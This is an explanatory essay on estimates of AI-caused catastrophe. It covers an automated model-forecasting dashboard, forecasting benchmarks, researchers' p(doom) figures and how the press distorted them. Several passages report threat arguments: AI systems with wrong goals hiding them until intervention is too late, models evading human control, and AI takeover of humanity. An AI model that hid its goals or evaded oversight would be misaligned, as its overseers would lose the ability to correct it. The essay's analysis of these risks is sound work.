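### A dashboard of four models

On September 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by four leading models (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The institute chooses the models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. According to the project's page,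 *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources.

The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts. The threshold for a global catastrophe is again 10% of humanity, and for the AI figures AI must be the proximate cause. The medians on September 10, 2026 were:

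| Period | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The institute's human experts had given lower answers to a similar question that spring, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

The AI figures grow much faster than the length of the period they cover. A constant risk of 0.01% a year would add up to about 0.24% by 2050, but the forecast for that date is 6%. From 2031 to 2050, the forecasts imply an average risk of just under 0.3% a year, almost thirty times the risk in the first year. The long-range figures therefore depend almost entirely on assumptions about how dangerous future AI systems will be, and an uneventful year would provide very little evidence about whether they are right.

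For 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. Because the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, the other three models must each have given at least about 4.5%, far more than Opus 5. Replacing Opus 5 with a model that answered 7% would probably raise the median, even though nothing in the world had changed.

The dashboard runs weekly and replaces its models as better ones appear, so any figure from it needs a date. *The problem with P(doom)*, by the columnist Tim Harford (2026), first published on September 23, gave the chance of an AI catastrophe as less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The 2050 figure is at least one percentage point lower than that of September 10, but his figure for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 was still 8.5%. Good news about AI should have lowered the total as well as the AI figure,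 so the drop more likely reflects variation in the models' answers.

AIRO also has each model forecast the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then estimate the risk if AI turns out more or less capable than it predicted. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The same increase would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

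Kauk's 10.2% and AIRO's 12.3% by 2100 are estimates of different things, so their similarity doesn't mean they confirm each other. A permanent AI takeover in which nobody died would count as Kauk's outcome but not as AIRO's headline outcome, though AIRO's dashboard has a separate question on disempowerment. An AI disaster that killed a fifth of humanity, and from which the survivors recovered, would count as AIRO's headline outcome but not as Kauk's. Kauk's question has no deadline, while every AIRO forecast has one. Kauk's average also includes many small and old models that answered from their training alone, whereas AIRO uses four of the best models and gives them access to news. Neither figure can serve as an upper or lower limit for the other.

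### How good the models are at forecasting

The main reason to take such forecasts seriously is the models' performance on ForecastBench, a test that the institute runs on questions about future events. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the institute generates the rest from data series such as share prices. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update on the test by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5.

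By July 2026 the gap had apparently closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system combines several models with a process for finding and filtering recent information. Comparing its accuracy with that of superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. This is compatible with equal accuracy but does not prove it, because a test on a small sample can miss a real difference.

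The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions two years later. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to superforecasters' usual method. This objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and therefore has an interest in the result.

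A more damaging problem is that ForecastBench gives participants the current market price with each market question. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent reanalysis, compared 527 entries with the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after correction for multiple testing. The two that came closest to beating the market were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median.

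Dominus also compared the institute's own baseline models with and without the price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Their median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price as the forecast would have scored about 70.9. These models lacked the research tools that AIRO's models have, so AIRO's may do much better without a price. A price set by people with money at stake is a good starting point for a forecast, but no comparable price exists for human extinction. The nearest substitutes are the published estimates of researchers and panels, and nobody has been able to check their accuracy.

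Skill on one type of question may also fail to carry over to another. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) argues that language models' forecasting ability depends on what they are asked. A long data series, or at least a record of similar past events, is often available for ForecastBench questions that resolve within weeks or months, but neither is available for the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

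### Whether agreement among models is evidence

The agreement among these estimates is less impressive than it would be among 241 people answering independently, because language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which include human estimates of this risk. In Kauk's study, 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and others may have drawn on such sources without mentioning them. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, modified by the training developers use to shape a model's behavior.

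Averaging more estimates helps less when their errors are correlated. If n equally accurate estimates have errors with an average correlation of r, their mean is only as accurate as the mean of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. For 241 models, that is fewer than 10 independent estimates if the correlation is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5. Nobody knows the true correlation for this question, but the models' shared training text is good reason to expect a high one.

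Web research does not solve this. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, with 212 sources. A competing system answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Alexander found the agreement encouraging but noted that the real test would be to wait until 2040. The three may agree because they are all right, or because they relied on the same published evidence and misread it in the same way.

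Another problem is that AIRO's models can find the human panel's forecasts online, and now AIRO's earlier results. A model that adjusts its estimate toward those numbers counts the same opinions again, as people do when they defer to colleagues who have already deferred to others. Even without this double counting, four models from two companies would be a small sample.

Kauk suggests testing how much the models merely repeat published estimates by training a model on text with those estimates removed and then asking it the same question. If its answer were still near 10%, it could not be a simple copy of those estimates, although the model would still have learned from the arguments of the people who made them. Until somebody runs this test, the agreement among Kauk's 241 models is less informative than the disagreement between Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, whose forecasts for 2050 differed by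 a factor of five even though both had access to the same web.

### Testing models on harder questions

Forecasts of catastrophe are most useful if they show what would change the risk, which requires conditional forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind top superforecasters. The institute was preparing a benchmark to measure this. AIRO already has models make conditional forecasts, including preliminary ones for different policies, although nobody has yet shown that models can do this well.

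Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a policymaker. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident, after which a safety law passes 80% of the time. Without an accident, it passes 10% of the time. Suppose also that the law cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 10% after an accident and from 2% to 1% otherwise. The probability of catastrophe is then 7% if the law passes and under 3% if it does not, because the law mostly passes after an accident, when the risk is already higher. A policymaker who took the difference between these forecasts to be the law's effect would oppose the law, even though it reduces the risk in both cases.

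The remedy is to forecast separately for worlds with and without an accident, and for every other circumstance that affects both the law and the risk. Ten such circumstances with two possibilities each give 1,024 combinations, which a model can handle but are too many for a human panel. To check whether models can do this well, the institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the decision's effect, then compare it with the forecast. Alexander admits that the real world is harder to predict than a game, but he thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts may be similar in both.

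The economist Jason Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes testing models on outcomes that are related to catastrophe but occur more often, such as security incidents short of disaster, the performance of unreleased models, and how much one AI system can speed up the training of another. He wants models to beat superforecasters or prediction markets on such questions before anyone concludes that they can forecast catastrophic risk. He also wants every conditional forecast to be as precise as a betting contract. His example is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people worldwide by June 1, 2029, if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards, and if access to that model contributes substantially to the incident.

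AIRO includes some outcomes that could serve the same purpose, since its forecasts extend down to much smaller losses of life and money. Harford regards this as an advantage because people can observe such losses and may learn from them about the larger risks. A model that predicted the smaller losses well could still be wrong about the chance that one of them would grow into a catastrophe.

Models have done badly at forecasting the speed of AI progress, which matters a great deal here. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. He cites their forecast from the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts do not accept that forecasting AI is a special problem. But if the models are still underestimating progress, their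 own forecasts suggest that AIRO's estimates of catastrophe are probably too low, since the forecasts for 2030 rose by 42% when the models assumed faster progress.

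## Numbers given by individual researchers, including 70 percent

The probabilities quoted in newspapers and podcasts mostly come from individual researchers, who tend to give them in interviews or online discussions, without the written premises of Carlsmith's report or the fixed wording of a survey question. Readers often have to work out from a researcher's other statements which event the number refers to and how the researcher arrived at it. One of the best-known numbers is 70%, which Daniel Kokotajlo has given in some form since 2023.

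### The 70 percent figure

In 2023, while he worked at OpenAI forecasting AI progress, Kokotajlo replied to a skeptical post online that AI doom was "70% likely" and that people who put it below about 20% were "being very unreasonable". If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes the remark. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He now runs the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

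He did not define doom or give a deadline. Later in the same discussion he accepted that an AI system that took over the world might plausibly leave people alive, though he still expected such a takeover to be very bad. His 70% therefore seems to include some futures in which humans survive.

In the same discussion, Kokotajlo came closer to deriving the 70% than in any of his other statements about it. Another participant had listed several developments that kept his own estimate at 20–30%, and Kokotajlo wrote down how likely he found each of them. He gave a 20% chance that researchers would find a good description of the values an AI system should have. People could still fail after that, so this accounted for only about a third, or 10 points, of his 30% chance of avoiding doom. The other 20 points or so came from the possibility, which he also put at 20%, that humans would agree not to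 build the most dangerous kinds of AI for several years. These were quick guesses that he made after giving the total, and he said he felt "much more uncertain and unstable" about his p(doom) than about when AGI would arrive.

A reader remembered that Kokotajlo had recently said 85%. Kokotajlo said he had lowered the figure mostly because of how people were responding. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had said publicly that they were worried, the public and elites had taken warnings more seriously than he expected, and the big AI companies were acknowledging that superintelligence might kill everyone. Rapid AI progress had not raised his estimate, because he had already expected it. Another participant also thought things were going better than expected but had become more pessimistic, because the best futures they had hoped for, such as AI progress stalling below human level, had also become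 less likely.

The figure reached a much larger audience in June 2024 through a New York Times article, which the NZ Herald reprinted. The article reported that Kokotajlo put the probability that advanced AI "will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity" at 70%. The wording is the reporter's, and catastrophic harm could include events far less severe than extinction. The article doesn't state what period the 70% covers or how it was derived. It also reports a separate forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2027.

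In April 2025 Kokotajlo raised the figure slightly, to 70–80%, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. By July 2026 it was back to 70% in the publicity for *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026), his interview on the British podcast The Diary Of A CEO. The episode's title refers to a 70% chance of AI "going horribly wrong", but its description calls this a 70% chance of human extinction, a much narrower outcome.

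Two weeks later, he was more precise in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, saying it was "more likely than not under current conditions" that AI systems would turn on humanity. He argued that companies racing one another would move too fast and that the systems' work would become too complex for people to understand. A system with the wrong goals might also hide them until it was too late to intervene.

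In the same interview, Kokotajlo gave about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. Plan A is his team's proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until about 2040, and the team thinks there is a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt something like it. If his overall estimate is still 70% and refers to the same outcome, the risk without Plan A would be between 73% and 84%. He could therefore answer 15%, 70% or 80% without changing his mind, depending on what the question assumes about policy.

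Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also gave 70%, in September 2025. People repeat his number without saying what outcome it refers to, by what date, under what condition or how he reached it. He and Kokotajlo may expect much the same future, but we cannot tell from the matching percentages alone.

### Hinton, Bengio and Irving

Adjusting for other people's opinions can change an estimate greatly. In June 2024, it lowered Hinton's from over 50% to 10–20%. If his own figure is 50% and he takes everyone else's to be 5%, the median among AI researchers in 2023, he would have to give his own judgment between one ninth and one third of the weight for a weighted average to come to 10–20%.

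Such an adjustment also depends on knowing what the others believe. Earlier in the same video, Hinton attributed 99.999% confidence to Yudkowsky. *If Anyone Builds It* corrects this attribution and calls 99.999% "an insane degree of confidence".

Hinton's most recent statements are about a different event, human extinction from AI in the next ten years. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" of that risk, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He was only calling the figure reasonable, and he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. He has also told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". If 10% were his own estimate and his total were still 10–20%, at most ten percentage points would remain for later extinction and for futures in which humans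 survive but lose control, which would be surprisingly little for someone whose independent impression is over 50%.

Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, is unusual in having given some of the estimates behind his number. In July 2023 he said that he "got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". He started from a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade. He then estimated a more than 50% chance that AI systems, or people using them, would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale.

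Those two inputs multiply to more than 25%, so reaching 20% requires at least one more step with a probability below 80%. That step might be the chance that a large-scale attack causes catastrophic damage, though Bengio's published remarks do not specify it. His figure also includes deliberate misuse by people, which Carlsmith excluded.

If the catastrophe requires human-level AI, Bengio's 20% implies a 40% risk once such AI exists (0.2 / 0.5). A reader who is now certain that human-level AI will arrive within the decade could therefore double his estimate without disagreeing with him about anything else. Bengio does not seem to have published an updated figure. In March 2026 he warned Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", but IBTimes Australia quotes no new percentage from him.

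Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, gave a probability of 50% in October 2026. His figure applies only if somebody builds superintelligence, and it reflects his personal uncertainty. A 50% estimate can reflect strong arguments on both sides or very little knowledge, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

### Near zero and near certainty

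LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the founder of AMI Labs, gave the lowest estimate among well-known researchers, under 0.01%, in April 2024. It is usually quoted with his remark that an AI catastrophe is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. He gave no time frame and published no calculation, although he has explained elsewhere why he expects people to develop countermeasures as AI improves.

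LeCun's latest position, from 2026, is vaguer. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, he considers any number a wild guess but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Someone who accepted that figure could put the risk from AI at 0.5%, fifty times LeCun's earlier limit, and still agree with his 2026 statement.

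Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 99.9% within the next 100 years, and elsewhere at 99.99% and 99.999999%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 under the first figure and 1 in 100 million under the last, though the percentages look similar.

A persuasive argument that nobody can control advanced AI permanently would not be enough to justify Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99%. Humanity might still avoid catastrophe because the argument contains a mistake or because people never build such a system. If humanity would be safe in either case, he must give the two together no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance. Whether people build such a system depends on a century of political decisions, and it is hard to see how anyone could predict those with so much confidence.

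Yudkowsky and Soares are often grouped with Yampolskiy, but their claim is conditional. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. They see no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level, and they expect a system's eventual goals to differ from what its developers intended. They also point out that developers grow neural networks through training and can't inspect what a network is planning the way engineers can inspect a machine they designed.

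Someone could accept all of this and still give a low overall probability if they were confident that governments would ban the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares object to a single p(doom) partly for this reason. On If Anyone Builds It, they call it defeatist and prefer several probabilities, each conditional on a different response from society. One person may say 90% because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think the world can but won't. If most people mean the second but everyone thinks they mean the first, high estimates could discourage the efforts that would have prevented the disaster.

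Soares's earlier estimate of more than 90% for ruin shows that the two are not optimistic about such a ban. But to refute the book, a critic has to dispute its claims about what would happen after superhuman AI is built. The LessWrong post *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* does this by rejecting the idea that a human victory would be as unlikely as beating the chess program Stockfish. It gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone.

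### Which of them disagree

In the table below, a dash means that the figure circulates without that detail.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 70% | "Doom", apparently including takeover | — | — | 2023 |
| Kokotajlo | 70% | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity (reporter's wording) | — | — | June 2024 |
| Kokotajlo | 70–80% | — | — | — | April 2025 |
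| Kokotajlo | More likely than not | AI systems turn on humanity | — | Current conditions | July 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | About 15% | Total catastrophe | — | Plan A | July 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | 70% | — | — | — | September 2025 |
| Hinton | Over 50% (own view), 10–20% (after deference) | "Existential threat" | — | — | June 2024 |
| Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | 10 years | — | September 2026 |
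| Bengio | About 20% | "Catastrophic" | — (assumes a 50% chance of human-level AI within 10 years) | — | July 2023 |
| Irving | 50% | — | — | Superintelligence is built | October 2026 |
| LeCun | Under 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | — | — | April 2024 |
| Yampolskiy | 99.9% or more | — | 100 years (for the 99.9%) | — | — |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near certainty | Everyone dies | — | Superhuman AI is built with present methods | 2025 |

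Irving and Bengio may hardly disagree, although Irving's estimate is 50% and Bengio's is 20%. Most of the apparent gap arises because Bengio allows for the possibility that nobody builds human-level AI within a decade. His estimate implies a risk of about 40% once such AI exists, which is close to Irving's 50% for superintelligence.

Much of the gap between Kokotajlo's 70% and Hinton's 10–20% may come from how far each defers to other people's opinions. Hinton's own view, before he allows for those opinions, is that catastrophe is more likely than not. It is unclear how far Kokotajlo's 70% allows for them.

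Kokotajlo's 70% is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty than it looks, because his figure includes the chance that people hold off building dangerous AI, while they assume that someone builds it. That chance accounted for two thirds of his hope in 2023. If such restraint had a 20% chance and always prevented doom, his 70% would fall entirely within the other 80% of cases, and the risk if people went ahead would be 70 / 80, or about 88%.

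Kokotajlo discussed the same question with the participant who gave 20–30%. Someone in the discussion pointed out that 70% and 20% are fairly close in log odds. The odds differ by a factor of about nine, so moderately strong evidence would be enough to move from one to the other. Kokotajlo replied that the lower figure made sense only to someone who thought things would go well by default, a view he found very hard to understand. The other participant did not hold that view. He expected doom if people made only small efforts to avoid it, and his estimate was lower because he expected them to make substantial efforts.

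LeCun really does disagree with the others. For his figure to be compatible with Irving's 50%, he would have to think superintelligence has at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of ever being built, but he usually argues that people will manage advanced AI safely, not that it is impossible. He and Yampolskiy differ even more. Moving from LeCun's 0.01% to Yampolskiy's 99.99% would require evidence that is about 100 million times more likely if doom is coming than if it is not. Different definitions or deadlines are unlikely to explain that gap.

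### Why a list of names is not a sample

Famous people's estimates become public because somebody asked them for a number or because they wanted to share one, and an editor then chooses which ones to include. A researcher who has never thought about extinction, or who refuses to put a number on it, is unlikely to appear. These numbers therefore can't be used to estimate what researchers as a whole think. A random sample would allow that, because every member of the group would have a known chance of being chosen.

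The collection on If Anyone Builds It includes only scientists who signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It is a useful record of what those scientists have said, but it could not have included LeCun and does not show how many of his colleagues share his view. Similarly, IBTimes Australia chose its five experts because they had warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. Other lists include technology journalists, a live streamer and a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission alongside researchers.

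The entries also give probabilities of different events. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put her own chance of dying because of AI before 2100 at about 20%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, gave "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" as the probability of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. He gave this figure in 2011, before today's AI systems existed, but one widely used list dates it to 2025.

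Even in a complete list, the estimates would not all be independent. Kokotajlo lowered his in 2023 partly because Hinton and Bengio had spoken out, and Hinton adjusted his public figure substantially to account for other people's views. An average would therefore count some opinions several times. It would also depend heavily on which extreme figures the editor had included. For example, the average of LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates is about 50%, which is far from what either believes.

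### What inside knowledge adds

Someone who works at an AI company may know how capable its unreleased models are, whether its safety procedures work in practice, and what colleagues say in private. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's deployment safety board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before release, rarely seemed to slow anything down. He said he had been told that a test of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India went ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft disputed his account when the article appeared.

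Documents and other witnesses can confirm or refute a claim of this kind, which makes it more valuable to outsiders than his 70%. It is also relevant to one part of the estimate, the chance that companies will deploy dangerous systems despite their own rules. But an insider has no special knowledge of how governments will react to a disaster or how hard it will be to align a system that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, has no special knowledge of these things either.

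When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he was prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his wealth, because he would not sign an agreement that barred him from criticizing the company. This is good evidence that he believes what he says, though it does not make his forecast more accurate.

His own figures suggest that the effect of inside knowledge is hard to see in a single probability. In 2023 he lowered his estimate from 85% to 70%, partly because attention to the dangers was growing inside OpenAI. By April 2024 he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and he resigned. Two months later, the New York Times reported his estimate as 70%. Either better news from elsewhere had offset what he saw at OpenAI, or his estimate was too rough to reflect his loss of confidence.

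## How the numbers are reported and what audiences take from them

The public alarm in September 2026 about the odds of human extinction began with two posts on X, only one of which contained a number. Journalists, columnists and even a forecasting organization changed important details when they repeated that number and older estimates.

### Two posts and an interview

On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the initial training of large models. In the post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, though he thought preventing a global race might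 require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. In Coxon's account, researchers see the dangers and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

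The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He replied to Coxon soon afterward, writing that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

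Hubinger also wrote that present models posed little risk, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. His figure allows for the possibility that nobody builds such a system in time, so he presumably thinks the risk would be higher if someone did.

Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI could cause human extinction within the next few years, stressing that this was his own view, not the company's. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*, he said current alignment methods could only "nudge" AI systems toward better behavior. He described the industry's tentative plan as building AI that can align its successors better than people can align today's systems.

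Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios reported over 110 million views, and another Fortune article (2026) reported over 150 million. One person can view a post several times, so the audience was probably smaller than the first report suggests.

On September 9, Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC program *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton if he, too, would put the risk of human extinction from AI in the next ten years above 10%. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* reports that he answered that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. When Derbyshire repeated the 10% figure, he said "Yes", and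 she replied, "Wow... oh my God." *Newsnight* opened its post about the interview with this exchange, which does not include his remark that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

Several outlets then explained p(doom) to the public. Axios told readers that no scientific method can determine the odds, and that "doom" means extinction to some people and the loss of human control or the collapse of civilization to others. Its earlier article, *Behind the Curtain* (June 2025), defined p(doom) more narrowly, as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. A reader comparing estimates from the two articles could easily miss the change in definition.

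The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* also presented the optimists' reasons. They argue that people prevented most of the disasters predicted from nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K computer bug by fixing problems as they appeared. They think even a very powerful AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would make the most dangerous attacks easier to stop.

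Politicians reacted within days. Senator Bernie Sanders, who was preparing legislation to ban superintelligence, took the posts as an admission by the people building the technology. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected the warning.

### The charge that it was marketing

Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Many commentators thought the two were connected. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) also describes the warnings as advertising for the technology's power.

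*Domedagen är AI-branschens bästa säljargument*, a column in the Swedish business publication Dagens PS, found it suspicious that Coxon's post had drawn 140 million views from an account that had hardly posted before. It suggested that someone had promoted the post, but offered no evidence. Others suspect a different motive, that the largest AI companies want regulation that would make it harder for new competitors to emerge.

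Before the September posts, CBS News had already reported that some people in Silicon Valley accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of exaggerating the risks to help the company's reputation and business. Amodei replied that his concerns were genuine and that people could already verify some of what he said.

Coxon had already written that his warning was not a "marketing stunt". He said that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. Outsiders can't check what people told him privately, but he was leaving the industry, so he had less reason than a current employee to promote its products.

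In a fuller reply, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as those who work there. He cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey, in which over half of the respondents gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, and says most of them were academics with no company affiliation. He also argues that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb" and points out that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, in some cases before the industry existed.

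The early warnings are good evidence that the executives did not invent their fears to sell a product. The survey is weaker support for Alexander's claim, because it shows that concern is common outside the companies but not that it is as strong there as inside them. A company could still find a sincere warning useful in its marketing, so Alexander goes too far in calling all the cynical explanations "clearly false". Still, a company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to want a senior employee to announce that it has no plan for its most dangerous future product.

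If a commercial motive were proven, it would be a reason to give less weight to Hubinger's judgment. Neither that motive nor his sincerity would show whether the true risk is above or below 10%.

### How the numbers changed in the retelling

Amodei gave his best-known estimate on September 17, 2025, at a conference in Washington, when Jim VandeHei of Axios asked for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said he really hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". He put the chance of things going "really, really well" at 75%, as TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* also reported. In the quoted answer, he gave no deadline and did not explain what "badly" includes.

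Journalists supplied their own explanations of Amodei's 25% figure. Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar took Amodei to mean a wider range of outcomes, including serious misuse of AI and threats to whole societal systems. Windows Central wrote of AI "dooming us all", although the web address of its article links the 25% to job losses.

A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of "human extinction within the next few decades". It linked to the Axios report, but in the answer quoted there, Amodei mentioned neither extinction nor decades.

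The institute used his 25% figure to illustrate how widely forecasts differ, comparing it with its expert panel's estimates of an AI-caused catastrophe, which were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The panel's threshold for a catastrophe is lower than extinction, so anyone who gave extinction by 2050 a 25% chance would have to give such a catastrophe at least the same chance, more than twelve times the panel's estimate.

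Amodei's actual words are compatible with a much smaller disagreement. Paul Christiano, for example, gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future, but only a 20% chance that most humans would die. Nobody can tell from Amodei's answer how he would divide his 25%, but if he divided it in the same proportion, he would give about an 11% chance that most humans would die, and a lower chance of extinction.

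Hubinger's estimate was clearer than Amodei's because he specified both the outcome and the period, but writers still changed it. Shendruk (2026) quotes him correctly in her newsletter issue *Stop trusting the extinction math*, but soon afterward describes the figure as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. The Los Angeles Times gives the period as "within the next decade" in its article but "this decade" in the summary at the top. A decade from Hubinger's post ends in September 2036. Both publications may have combined his number with Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade".

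The change more than doubles the risk for the years up to 2030. If Hubinger's figure were exactly 10% and the risk were the same every year, the risk through the end of 2030 would be about 4.4%. He may put it lower, since he is worried about systems that nobody has built yet.

The French-language Canadian newspaper L'Express attributed Hubinger's estimate to Coxon. It reported that Coxon was convinced there was a 10% probability of AI killing all humans within ten years, and that he was referring to p(doom), a term that does not appear in the posts as Hindustan Times quotes them. The misattribution matters because readers may discount a number from Coxon, who had just quit in protest, while Hubinger was still in charge of the work he was describing.

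L'Express also dropped the words "more than" from Hubinger's estimate. He gave only a lower limit, so his estimate could be 11% or 60%. The Dagens PS columnist reports the figure as over 10%, then criticizes it as an exact number, "not nine, not eleven". He argues that this precision is the sales pitch, but he added the precision himself, since 11% is consistent with what Hubinger wrote. Similarly, when Derbyshire asked Hinton about a risk greater than 10%, Hinton replied only that 10% was not unreasonable.

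News reports can also attribute an individual's estimate to a group. The Los Angeles Times summary attributes Hubinger's figure to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", although the article names only him as the source. In its June 2025 article, Axios mentioned Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20% and Amodei's range of 10–25%, then generalized from these two executives to "the very makers of AI", who it said see a chance of 1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5.

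### Two ways to hear 10 percent

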